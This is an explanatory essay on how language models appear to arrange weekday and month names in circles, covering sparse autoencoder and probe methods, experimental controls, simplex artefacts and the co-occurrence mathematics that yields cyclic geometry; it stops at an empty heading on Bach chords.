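# Control categories and confounds in studies of cyclic and temporal representations in language models

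## What does it mean to say that a language model holds the days of the week in a circle?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and the field of interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of the field's better-known findings is that in several models, these numbers place the seven days of the week roughly in a circle, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months of the year form a similar circle.

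The circle might mean that the network represents the week as a cycle, that it represents time, or that it answers calendar questions by moving around the circle. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

### From a word to a point

A language model takes in text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are usually split into several. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), a preprint on the weekday circle, reports that each of the seven weekday names is a single token in all three models studied (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL). This is convenient because a researcher then has only one position in the sentence to examine for each name.

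For each token the model looks up a starting list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step (leaving out a rescaling) as

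$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has added its part. The running total $h_\ell$ for one token is that token's activation at layer $\ell$. In Mistral 7B an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so the word "Tuesday" in "On Tuesday, she missed her train" has 32 activations, each of them a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the point for "Tuesday" depends on "On" but not on the train.

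The same name gets a different activation in each sentence, so researchers represent the position of Tuesday by a centroid, the average activation of one member of the category over many prompts. Gupta and colleagues averaged over 20 sentence templates for each day. Averaging hides much of the variation between sentences. When they took weekday names from ordinary web text instead, the activations of a single day scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of that scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days in the same direction. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius.

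A plot can't show 4,096 dimensions, so researchers plot principal components instead. The first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. A flat plot keeps only two components. Seven centroids can spread over at most six dimensions, so a plot of the week can discard up to four, and two days that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the model.

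A probe is a simple model, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. One could train a probe on the activations for weekday names in a thousand sentences, then test whether it picks the right day in new sentences. Success shows that the activations contain the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the language model uses it.

### How the circles turned up

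Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for concepts that a model represents with more than one dimension, and weekdays were among those they found. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many at once. It approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by $\mathbf{D}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{x})$, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the directions, $\mathbf{E}$ computes how much of each to use, and ReLU sets negative amounts to zero. Researchers call the directions features. In good cases, a feature is active only on one recognisable kind of text.

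Two features in such a dictionary could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder does better by learning many features that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues observed this when they trained one on an artificial circle with ten features to spare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later gave a more general account, in which an autoencoder can capture a curved arrangement either through a compact group of features that together span it or through features that each cover one stretch of it. Either way, the circle is spread over several features, and researchers have to regroup them to recover it.

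Engels and colleagues did this by clustering features whose directions were similar. For GPT-2-small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, they sorted roughly 25,000 features at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, they linked each of 65,536 features at layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, cut the weak links, and got about 2,700 clusters. For each cluster, they used the autoencoder to reconstruct activations from only that cluster's features, dropped the tokens on which none of those features were active, and plotted the principal components of the remaining reconstructions. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye for GPT-2 and about 2,000 for Mistral.

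In one GPT-2 cluster, the points for the seven days of the week form clumps around a ring in calendar order, and another cluster shows the same pattern for the twelve months. The rings appear in the second and third components. The first component, which the paper calls "intensity", appears in the plot as distance from the centre, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle. The same procedure found days and months again in Mistral, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

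A third GPT-2 cluster represents the years of the twentieth century, and Engels and colleagues call it circular too. But 1900 does not follow 1999 the way Monday follows Sunday. Either "circular" describes only the shape of the plotted points, or the paper uses the word for two quite different findings.

These plots show reconstructions from a handful of features, not whole activations, and people chose them from some 2,500 candidates, which would be worrying if nothing else supported them. However, the weekday cluster also ranked ninth of 1,000 on two statistical measures of whether a cluster needs two dimensions. And when Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B processed questions such as "Two days from Monday is", their ordinary activations on the day or month name formed circles in the top two components at many layers, though not all. The evidence that the circles exist is fairly strong, at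 least for small open models, but what they mean is less settled.

### Six claims

"The model holds the days of the week in a circle" can mean at least six things. This section lists them from weakest to strongest and gives, for each, an observation that would establish it without settling whether the next is true.

1. The category stands apart from other words. It would be enough to find one feature that is active on all seven names and on hardly anything else. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one in Google's Gemma-2-2B under the label "days of the week" (another language model wrote the label, so this is only an illustration). For months, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a numerical bar: a unit must be active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. A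 feature that responds equally to Monday and Thursday marks out the group and leaves the members indistinguishable.

2. The members can be told apart. A probe that picks the right day in new sentences would establish this. People use "separation" for this finding and also for the one above, which causes some confusion. The probe would do just as well if every day were equally far from every other, an arrangement called a simplex, in which there is no order at all. Engels and colleagues suggest breeds of dog as a possible case.

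3. The members lie in an order. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids follows the calendar, and it did for every ring they fitted. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so luck is a poor explanation. But imagine the days along a horseshoe, with Monday at one tip and Sunday at the other. The shortest closed route would still run through them in calendar order, with one long jump home at the end.

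4. The order closes into a cycle. In a cyclic order the last member is followed by the first, whereas an open order, such as card ranks or historical years, has two ends. What is needed is that Sunday lies about as near to Monday as Monday does to Tuesday, while Monday and Thursday stay farther apart. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found neighbouring days between 44 and 60 degrees apart around the centre. A regular seven-sided figure would have 51. That is a ring, at least in the plane they measured, but a ring need not concern time. The letter names of musical notes run from A to G and start again, and a model could arrange those just as neatly.

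5. Positions on the ring carry temporal content, meaning information about when something happens, beyond the identity and order of the names. Suppose the activation for "Monday" moved towards Tuesday as the stated hour grew later, and equally long remarks about the weather left it where it was. Engels and colleagues reported a shift with the time of day. Gupta and colleagues doubt that it encodes time, and describe the week as seven discrete states in a circle rather than a continuous ring. Even a clean result here would leave open whether later layers draw on the information.

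6. The model computes with the arrangement. To show this, an experimenter would change only the position on the ring, at the layer where the model works out the answer, and see the answer move by the matching number of days. With "Two days from Monday is", shifting Monday to Friday's place should turn Wednesday into Sunday. Engels and colleagues did change answers by intervening on the circle at the day's name, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, find that Llama-3.1-8B has the circles and nevertheless does the sum by ordinary base-10 addition.

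GPT-2 shows why evidence for one claim on this list should not be taken as evidence for the next. It has the weekday ring, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday sums that Engels and colleagues set it. Naming the same day every time would have scored 7. Mistral 7B, which has a similar-looking ring, got 31. The plots don't show what accounts for this difference.

A summary of the work from IAIFI, the research institute to which two of the paper's authors belong, describes the circles as "the actual computational machinery the models use to reason about time". This description claims both that the circles represent time and that the models compute with them, but a picture of a ring isn't enough to establish either claim.

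### Confounds and controls

An experiment can produce the expected result for a reason other than the one being tested. Suppose someone wants to know whether caffeine raises blood pressure, drinks a cup of coffee, and sees the reading go up. The fluid in the coffee could also explain the rise, since fluid alone raises some people's blood pressure for a while. The fluid is a confound, a property that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result.

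A negative control lacks the property under study but shares the suspected confound. Here, it is a cup of decaffeinated coffee. If blood pressure rises just as much after the decaf, caffeine is not needed to explain the rise. A positive control is a case in which the effect is already known to occur, such as a drug that reliably raises blood pressure. If the cuff shows no rise after the drug, it may be broken, so an unchanged reading after coffee is no evidence about caffeine.

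The example comes from *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* by Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), who label the cases differently. They call decaf the "control treatment level" and would count sitting quietly as the null control. Usage varies a good deal between fields, as they note. The sense used here is closer to that in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper that requires a negative control to be subject to the same confounding as the variable of interest and to have no causal link to it.

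In studies of weekday names, the controls are other categories of words. A negative control category lacks the claimed property, resembles the weekdays in other respects, and goes through every step of the same analysis. A positive control category is known to have the property, so it tests whether the analysis can detect it. The negative control needs to resemble the weekdays because they have so much in common besides their cycle. They are frequent, capitalised words that appear in similar sentences, and they form a closed set, a small fixed list that people can recite in full. Seven random nouns have no cycle, but they differ from the weekdays in so many other ways that their failure to form a ring would show very little.

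## Why do small closed sets of names stand apart from other words?

Researchers first noticed these orderly arrangements in the names of days and months, which are both calendar terms and closed sets. A closed set might separate cleanly from other words whatever its members refer to, so the arrangements may not be due to calendar meaning.

### A result from 25 categories

The most direct evidence comes from an independent researcher's grant application on Manifund, a website where people pledge money to small projects. The applicant first studied how days and months appear in activations, then expanded the word set from 77 tokens to 500, in 25 categories. The applicant reports that the pattern held for "small closed enumerable named sets" in general, and gives continents, zodiac signs, playing-card ranks and planets as examples.

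If that is right, the pattern requires neither a cycle nor a link to time. Continents, planets and card ranks support this conclusion, since continents have no standard order and the other two have an order with a beginning and an end. Zodiac signs do not support it, because they form a cycle and correspond to parts of the year.

The applicant does not define the measure, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is. "The pattern" might mean that a category stands apart from other words, that a probe can tell its members from one another, or that its members form a particular shape. It most likely means some kind of separation, because the next item on the applicant's list is a separate test, by patching, of "the mechanism" in the new categories. The applicant also doesn't say which categories failed, or whether any of them were open ones such as animals or foods. If no open categories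 failed, the result would be about categories in general and would not show that closed sets are special.

Many of the unnamed categories were probably larger. The days, the months and the four named examples have 59 members in total. If all six are among the 25 categories, the other 19 have 441 tokens, or about 23 each, unless the applicant counted several spellings of each name.

The work is unreviewed and used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. The applicant also discloses that the language model Claude edited the application. On its own, the work is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect closed sets to separate from other words because of how language models learn words.

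### What the members have in common

To choose the next token, a language model compares its final activation for the text so far, $\lambda(x)$, with a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write the step as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

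The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Tuesday} \mid x)}{P(\text{Thursday} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{Tuesday}) - \gamma(\text{Thursday})\big).$$

Suppose the text so far is "I'll see you on". Tuesday and Thursday are about equally likely, so the left side is close to zero, and the difference between their output vectors must be nearly perpendicular to $\lambda(x)$. Both are far likelier than "purple", so their vectors must have a much larger component along $\lambda(x)$ than the vector for "purple". Ordinary text contains many such contexts, so training pushes the output vectors of the seven day names to have similar components along the directions of $\lambda(x)$ in these contexts. These similar components make up the category's shared component.

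Something similar happens when a weekday name appears in the model's input. "Morning", "night" and "afternoon" often follow "Tuesday", and they follow "Thursday" about as often. The activations on the two names have to support nearly the same predictions, so they can be similar.

People also tend to name the members of a closed set together. A page that mentions Venus and Mars is likely to mention Jupiter, and a timetable may list all seven days. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured this kind of co-occurrence using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Words that were closer in WordNet appeared near each other more often, and the excess over chance fell roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. For simple word embeddings, which give each word a single vector learned from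 co-occurrence, they proved that the strongest directions of variation separate broad branches and weaker directions separate finer ones. In their example, one direction splits plants from animals, and weaker ones split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same broad-to-fine order in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google.

Open categories should show all this less clearly. "Dog" appears in stories, idioms and pet food advertisements, while "tardigrade" rarely appears outside biology, and few texts mention both. So more of what a model learns about each animal is specific to that animal, and the shared component is a smaller part of the whole. This argument is based on how people use the words. Nava and Wyart did not compare open categories with closed ones, and the grant application is unclear about that comparison.

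The names in a short, fixed list may not have a strong shared component either, because some have other senses. Most card ranks are number words, and "seven" usually has nothing to do with cards. Mercury is also a metal. Nava and Wyart avoided this problem by leaving out candidate words with more than one sense. A study of activations can instead use prompts that make the sense clear, but then some of what the members share may come from the prompt.

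There is good evidence for shared components, at least in larger categories. Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where a member should score 1 and an unrelated word 0. For most noun categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the held-out words also scored about 0. So a vector fitted to some mammals also picks out other mammals, and it does so because of what the words mean.

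They also found that the shared component can vary almost independently of the differences between members. Moving the final activation in the direction from plant to animal raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only 0.06, although individual pairs varied more.

All of this concerns output vectors, but the weekday circles appear in activations inside the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* makes the related criticism that the method handles only concepts that correspond to a single token.

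The example in that 2026 paper is "Babe Ruth" as a member of the category of baseball players. The 50-word minimum also prevents a single weekday from counting as its own category, because it has only a few spellings.

### When no pair is special

A category's shared component does not indicate how its members are arranged relative to one another. In the simplest case, no two members have any special connection.

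Let the set have $n$ members, and let $M$ be its co-occurrence matrix, the table of how much more or less often each pair appears together than chance predicts. Suppose that every pair of different members has the same entry $b$, and that every member has the same entry $a$ with itself. Then

$$M = (a-b)\,I + b\,J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the matrix whose entries are all 1. Nava and Wyart assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance in WordNet, and for a flat category this assumption leads to the same matrix, because $n$ names under one parent are all two steps apart. (Their own tests use trees that split in two at each branch.)

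$M$ has only two kinds of eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is an independent pattern of variation across the members, and its eigenvalue gives the strength of that pattern.

- The pattern that gives every member the same value has eigenvalue $a + (n-1)b$. This is the shared component.
- Any pattern whose values add up to zero has eigenvalue $a-b$, because $J$ turns it into zero. There are $n-1$ independent patterns of this kind, and they hold all the differences between members.

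With seven members, $a=5$ and $b=2$, the shared component has strength 17 and each of the six others has strength 3, so the set would stand well apart from other words and its members would still differ from one another.

Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average member, which removes the shared component. What remains is

$$C = (a-b)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}J\right),$$

with $n-1$ equal eigenvalues $a-b$. Simple word embeddings have inner products close to such a matrix, provided $a$ is larger than $b$. That is plausible, since a text that mentions Tuesday once tends to mention it again. The squared distance between the vectors of members $i$ and $j$ is then

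$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij} = 2(a-b).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$ or $j$, so the members are all the same distance apart and form a regular simplex, which has no order. Three members form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and seven form a shape that needs six dimensions.

When a set of $n$ names has no internal structure, its $n-1$ principal components have equal variance, so the first two carry $2/(n-1)$ of the total. That is a third for seven days or continents, 29% for eight planets, 18% for twelve months or zodiac signs, and 17% for thirteen card ranks. So if the first two components carry a third of the variance for the days of the week, that is not by itself evidence that a flat plot has captured something important about the week, because any seven names with no structure would give the same share.

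When the eigenvalues are equal, no pair of components is the best one to plot, and small fluctuations in the data determine which plane the analysis returns. The points for the seven days of the week form a regular heptagon in calendar order in one possible plane and in alphabetical order in another.

The same symmetry affects rotations. In six dimensions, some rotation carries each vertex of a seven-member simplex to the next, whatever order the vertices are put in. After a rotation in a plane failed, the Manifund applicant fitted one in all $n-1$ components and concluded that the code for days and months was "genuinely rotational". But a six-dimensional rotation from each day to the next would exist even if the days formed a simplex, so finding one is not evidence of a cycle.

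Real sets will only approximate the equal-pairs case. Europe and Asia probably appear together more often than Europe and Antarctica do. The weekdays depart from the equal-pairs case in a more regular way. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering* points out that "Monday" co-occurs with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with the other days. Such differences could turn a simplex into an ordered arrangement.

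### Why telling the members apart is cheap

A linear probe multiplies an activation $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $\beta$. Suppose we have $n$ points in $n-1$ dimensions and want the probe to return a chosen value $y_i$ for each point:

$$w^\top x_i + \beta = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

There are $n$ equations and $n$ unknowns ($n-1$ weights and the constant). If the points are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in a flat space of lower dimension, the equations have exactly one solution for every choice of values. The probe can therefore reproduce any labelling of the points, including a random one.

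There are 128 ways to divide the seven days of the week into two labelled groups. If the days lay on a ring in a flat plane, a straight line could produce only 44 of these divisions, because it can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest. It could separate the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. With all six dimensions available, a linear probe can produce all 128.

Activations have far more than six dimensions. Those of Mistral 7B have 4,096, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. It could perfectly sort 500 tokens, with one activation each, into 25 random categories. A perfect score on the data used for fitting is therefore worthless as evidence. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels, are a way to measure how much of a score comes from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

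Testing a probe on new sentences is better, but it is still an easy test for single-token names. Each name has its own starting vector, even in a network with random weights. A probe can therefore recognise Tuesday in a new sentence simply because the token is Tuesday, unless later layers cancel that vector or obscure it with information from the context.

A harder test of the category is to hold out some of its members. One could fit a probe to distinguish five of the days from other words, then test whether it classifies the other two as days. Passing this test requires a component that the days share. Park and colleagues did something similar with their larger categories. With only seven days, though, few can be held out, and the result may depend on which ones the researcher picks.

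### Simplices made of nonsense

Park and colleagues also argued that natural categories form simplices in a model's output space. If the vectors for three categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, lay on a single line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". If the vectors form a triangle, moving towards the "fish" corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes "fish" more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. They extended the argument to $k$ categories. If the model can produce every possible probability distribution over them, their vectors must form a shape with $k-1$ dimensions.

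They use "simplex" in a broader sense than the equal-distance one above. Their proof requires only that the vectors don't fit into fewer than $k-1$ dimensions, so the distances may differ. Seven days on a slightly crumpled ring would qualify, so a simplex in this sense doesn't rule out a cycle.

In plots of Gemma's output vectors, the words for mammals, birds and fish gathered around separate corners of a triangle, which agreed with the theory. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used Park and colleagues' code and settings to test whether other groups of words would do the same. They made up five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories also formed simplices, as did the animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with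 random, untrained ones.

High dimensionality largely explains this. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, that deviation is about 0.02, so the directions are almost perpendicular. Vectors of equal length that are all perpendicular to one another are also equally far apart, so they form a simplex even in the strict sense.

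Park and colleagues' method strengthens the effect, because it first rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where the rescaled vectors are exactly perpendicular. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes". The vector for "blegg" is then the average of the vectors for a, b and c, and it is perpendicular to the difference between any two of them. Park and colleagues had predicted this relation between a category and its members, but here it holds even though the category is arbitrary.

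Replying to the criticism on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described the shuffled controls the team had since added. These controls mostly concern a different prediction, that the vector for a category is perpendicular to the step from that category to one of its subcategories. At first the shuffled vectors also passed this test, because the words in the subcategory were also in the larger category. When the team fitted each vector on its own random 70% of the words, the real vectors still passed, but the shuffled ones failed, with cosines of around −0.2.

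Park did not dispute that random words form simplices, and said that the contribution there was to define category vectors that have a length as well as a direction. This seems to me the right place to draw the line

 between the two findings. A simplex appears whether or not the words have anything in common, so finding one among the names of a closed set is no evidence about that set. The shared component is a real finding, because it extends to words that the team left out of the fitting and disappears when they shuffle the vectors.

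Even so, word statistics alone may explain the perpendicularity. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on vectors computed only from their fitted co-occurrence curve, without a language model, and the cosines were again close to zero.

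## When do word statistics arrange a set in a circle?

When every pair of names in a set co-occurs equally often, the names form a simplex and have no order. Real names rarely co-occur so evenly. For example, writers mention January with February more often than with August. Some uneven patterns turn the simplex into a circle, some turn it into an open curve, and most produce no simple shape.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that a set forms a circle if how often two members appear together depends only on the number of steps between them around a cycle. The steps may be months, but the proof doesn't require them to involve time.

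### From pair counts to positions

Let $P_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen word of a text is word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$. Karkada and colleagues count words as nearby if they are at most 16 places apart, and give closer pairs more weight. The entry of the co-occurrence matrix for the two words is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

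The entry for a pair of words is zero if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. A pair that appears together three times as often as chance predicts has an entry of 1.

To a good approximation, word-embedding methods such as word2vec adjust the vector $w_i$ of each word $i$ until the inner product of $w_i$ and $w_j$ is as close as possible to $M_{ij}$ for all pairs at once. The solution is

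$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{|\lambda_1|}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{|\lambda_2|}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|\lambda_m|}\,\phi_m(i)\right),$$

where $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue in size, $\lambda_\mu$ is that eigenvalue, $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the eigenvector's entry for word $i$, and $m$ is the number of dimensions. An embedding therefore keeps the $m$ strongest patterns of co-occurrence in the vocabulary and drops the rest.

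If $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and $m$ is large enough to keep all of its eigenvalues, the inner products among the twelve month vectors are the entries of the 12-by-12 block of $M$ for the months. To predict the shape the months form, one only needs to remove the average month from this block and find the eigenvectors of the result.

### Why a cycle produces pairs of waves

Suppose the $n$ members of a set are numbered from 0 to $n-1$ around a cycle, and $M_{ij} = c(d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps from $i$ to $j$ by the shorter way round. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both members the same number of steps leaves the value unchanged. Each row of $M$ is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, so $M$ is a circulant matrix.

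Now take a wave that makes $k$ full turns around the cycle, with the value $\cos(\theta j)$ at member $j$, where $\theta = 2\pi k/n$. Multiplying it by $M$ adds up, for each member $j$, the values at the members $d$ steps away on either side, weighted by $c(d)$. Each such pair adds up to

$$\cos(\theta(j+d)) + \cos(\theta(j-d)) = 2\cos(\theta d)\cos(\theta j).$$

The factor $2\cos(\theta d)$ is the same for every member, so the multiplication rescales the wave without changing its form. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. For odd $n$, its eigenvalue is

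$$\lambda_k = c(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{(n-1)/2} c(d)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{n}\right).$$

(For even $n$, the member directly opposite counts once instead of twice.) The same argument works for the sine wave and gives the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues come in pairs. Each pair spans a plane, in which member $j$ has the position

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k j}{n}\right).$$

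For $k=1$, the members form a regular polygon in cyclic order. For $k=2$, they go round a second circle twice, and so on. The symmetry alone guarantees the circles, and the function $c$ determines their sizes.

### A worked week

Take seven days with $c(0)=1$, $c(1)=0.5$, $c(2)=0.2$ and $c(3)=0.1$. These are invented numbers. They mean that neighbouring days appear together about 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, and days three steps apart about 1.11 times as often. The first eigenvalue is

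$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 2(0.5 \times 0.623 - 0.2 \times 0.223 - 0.1 \times 0.901) \approx 1.35.$$

The other eigenvalues are $\lambda_2 \approx 0.54$ and $\lambda_3 \approx 0.30$. Each of the three occurs twice, so the centred variance is $2(1.35+0.54+0.30) \approx 4.4$. The first plane holds $2.71/4.4$, or about 62%, of this variance. It would hold 33% if the seven members had no order.

In the first plane, the days lie on a circle of radius 0.62, with consecutive days 51 degrees apart. In the second plane, the radius is 0.39 and consecutive days are 103 degrees apart. A plot of only that plane would also show an evenly spaced ring, but in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. The third ring has a radius of 0.29.

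The first plane also makes the week look more circular than it is. In that plane, Monday is 2.2 times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday. In all six dimensions, the squared distance between days $d$ steps apart is $2(c(0)-c(d))$, so Monday is a distance of 1.00 from Tuesday and 1.34 from Thursday. The days are in perfect cyclic order, but their full arrangement is still fairly close to a simplex.

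The 62% figure is not a benchmark for real weekdays either, because it depends heavily on $c(0)$, which describes how often a word appears near another copy of itself. Karkada and colleagues found that a smooth curve fitted the month data well except at distance zero. They point out that changing $c(0)$ shifts all the eigenvalues equally and so preserves their order. But it does change their shares, and with $c(0)=1.5$ the first plane of the example would hold only 50%.

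For months, they found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For a large set with this pattern, the eigenvalues are proportional to

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k^2}, \qquad k = \pi, 2\pi, 3\pi, \dots,$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$, measured in half-turns of the cycle. The slowest wave always has the largest eigenvalue. Even so, the first plane can hold at most $6/\pi^2$ of the variance, or 61%, however gradual the decline. At least 39% of a large, perfectly cyclic set of this kind is therefore missing from a flat plot.

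A three-dimensional plot shows some of the missing part. The third component rises and falls twice around the circle, bending the ring into the outline of a saddle. The saddle comes from the same symmetry as the ring, so it doesn't require a separate explanation.

### Orders with two ends

Historical years also appear together more often when they are close, but 1700 is not a neighbour of 2020. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for a long row of members with exponentially declining co-occurrence. Let $x$ run from −1 at one end of the row to 1 at the other. The components are again waves, alternately $\sin(kx)$ and $\cos(kx)$ (minus its average), and the eigenvalues have the same formula as before. What changes is the set of allowed values of $k$. Around a cycle, a wave must match up with itself where the ends join, so $k$ has to be a whole multiple of $\pi$, and both the sine and the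 cosine qualify. On a line there is no join. The sine waves must instead satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$, and the cosine waves

$$\tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}.$$

The two conditions have different solutions, so the eigenvalues are no longer paired. With $\sigma=1$, for instance, the first two eigenvalues are about 0.39 and 0.17 on a line, but both are about 0.18 on a cycle.

The first component separates one half of the row from the other, and the second separates the middle from both ends. The two form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. The higher components add more bends, which is why researchers who plot years or numbers in three dimensions often describe a rippled curve.

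Comparing the cyclic week in the worked example with two altered versions shows the difference. The first version cuts the week open between Sunday and Monday, so the days form a row from Monday to Sunday. Pairs up to three steps apart along the row keep their entries, and every more distant pair gets 0.1. This changes only three pairs. The entry for Sunday and Monday drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the entries for Saturday and Monday and for Sunday and Tuesday drop from 0.2 to 0.1. The second version has no order, so every pair gets 0.27, the average entry of the cyclic week. The three versions compare as follows.

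| | No order | Open order | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Equal for all pairs | Falls with distance along a line | Falls with distance around a ring |
| Eigenvalues after centring | 0.73 six times | 1.49, 1.16, 0.75, 0.50, 0.36, 0.31 | 1.35, 1.35, 0.54, 0.54, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Share of the first two components | 33% | 58% | 62% |
| Shape in the first two components | Arbitrary | Horseshoe with a gap | Closed ring |
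| Sunday to Monday, as a multiple of Monday to Tuesday (all dimensions) | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |

The share of variance distinguishes an ordered set from an unordered one but barely distinguishes a line from a ring. In theory, checking whether the eigenvalues come in equal pairs separates a line from a ring sharply, but in practice noise could easily turn two equal eigenvalues into 1.49 and 1.16.

The gap between the last member and the first is more informative. Measured around the centre of the horseshoe, Sunday and Monday are 91 degrees apart, while Monday and Tuesday are 25 degrees apart. On the closed ring, all seven pairs of adjacent days are separated by the same angle.

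### Months in Wikipedia

The theory is useful only if real text has the symmetry. In the preprint *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested this for the months using text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. The word "may" appears about six times as often as the other month names because it is usually a verb, so they first removed all but the cases next to another month or suitably placed beside a number, which were about 16% of the total.

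They then replaced each entry in the month table with the average of all entries at the same distance around the year, which reduced 78 numbers to seven, one for each distance from 0 to 6. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation among the original entries ($R^2 = 0.87$). Seven averages fitted to 78 random numbers would account for about 8%, or more if the numbers on the table's diagonal were high.

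Storan and colleagues used these averages to predict where each month should lie in the first four components. They rotated each predicted plane to fit the data, then measured the cosine between each month's predicted and actual positions. The average cosine was 0.96 with the real month labels and 0.35 with shuffled labels. The shuffled average is above zero because the rotation can fit some of the noise. Without the correction for "may", the average for the real labels was 0.90.

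This is good evidence that the months lie in calendar order and that word statistics account for it, but weaker evidence that they form a closed loop. Under the same procedure, the open horseshoe from the worked example has a cosine of about 0.97 with its predicted ring and an $R^2$ of 0.94. The two leading eigenvalues for the months, 2.17 and 1.59, differ by a larger factor than those of the horseshoe. The months also advance around the first circle by a median of 31 degrees, close to the predicted 30, but one wide gap between December and January would barely change the median.

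The co-occurrence entry for December and January would settle the matter, and the larger study helps here. Karkada and colleagues used 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and plotted month co-occurrence against distance around the year, with error bars showing the variation from month to month. A single cyclic curve fitted well. They also treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as one word, and the 365 dates followed the closed curves that the theory predicts.

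### Chords in Bach

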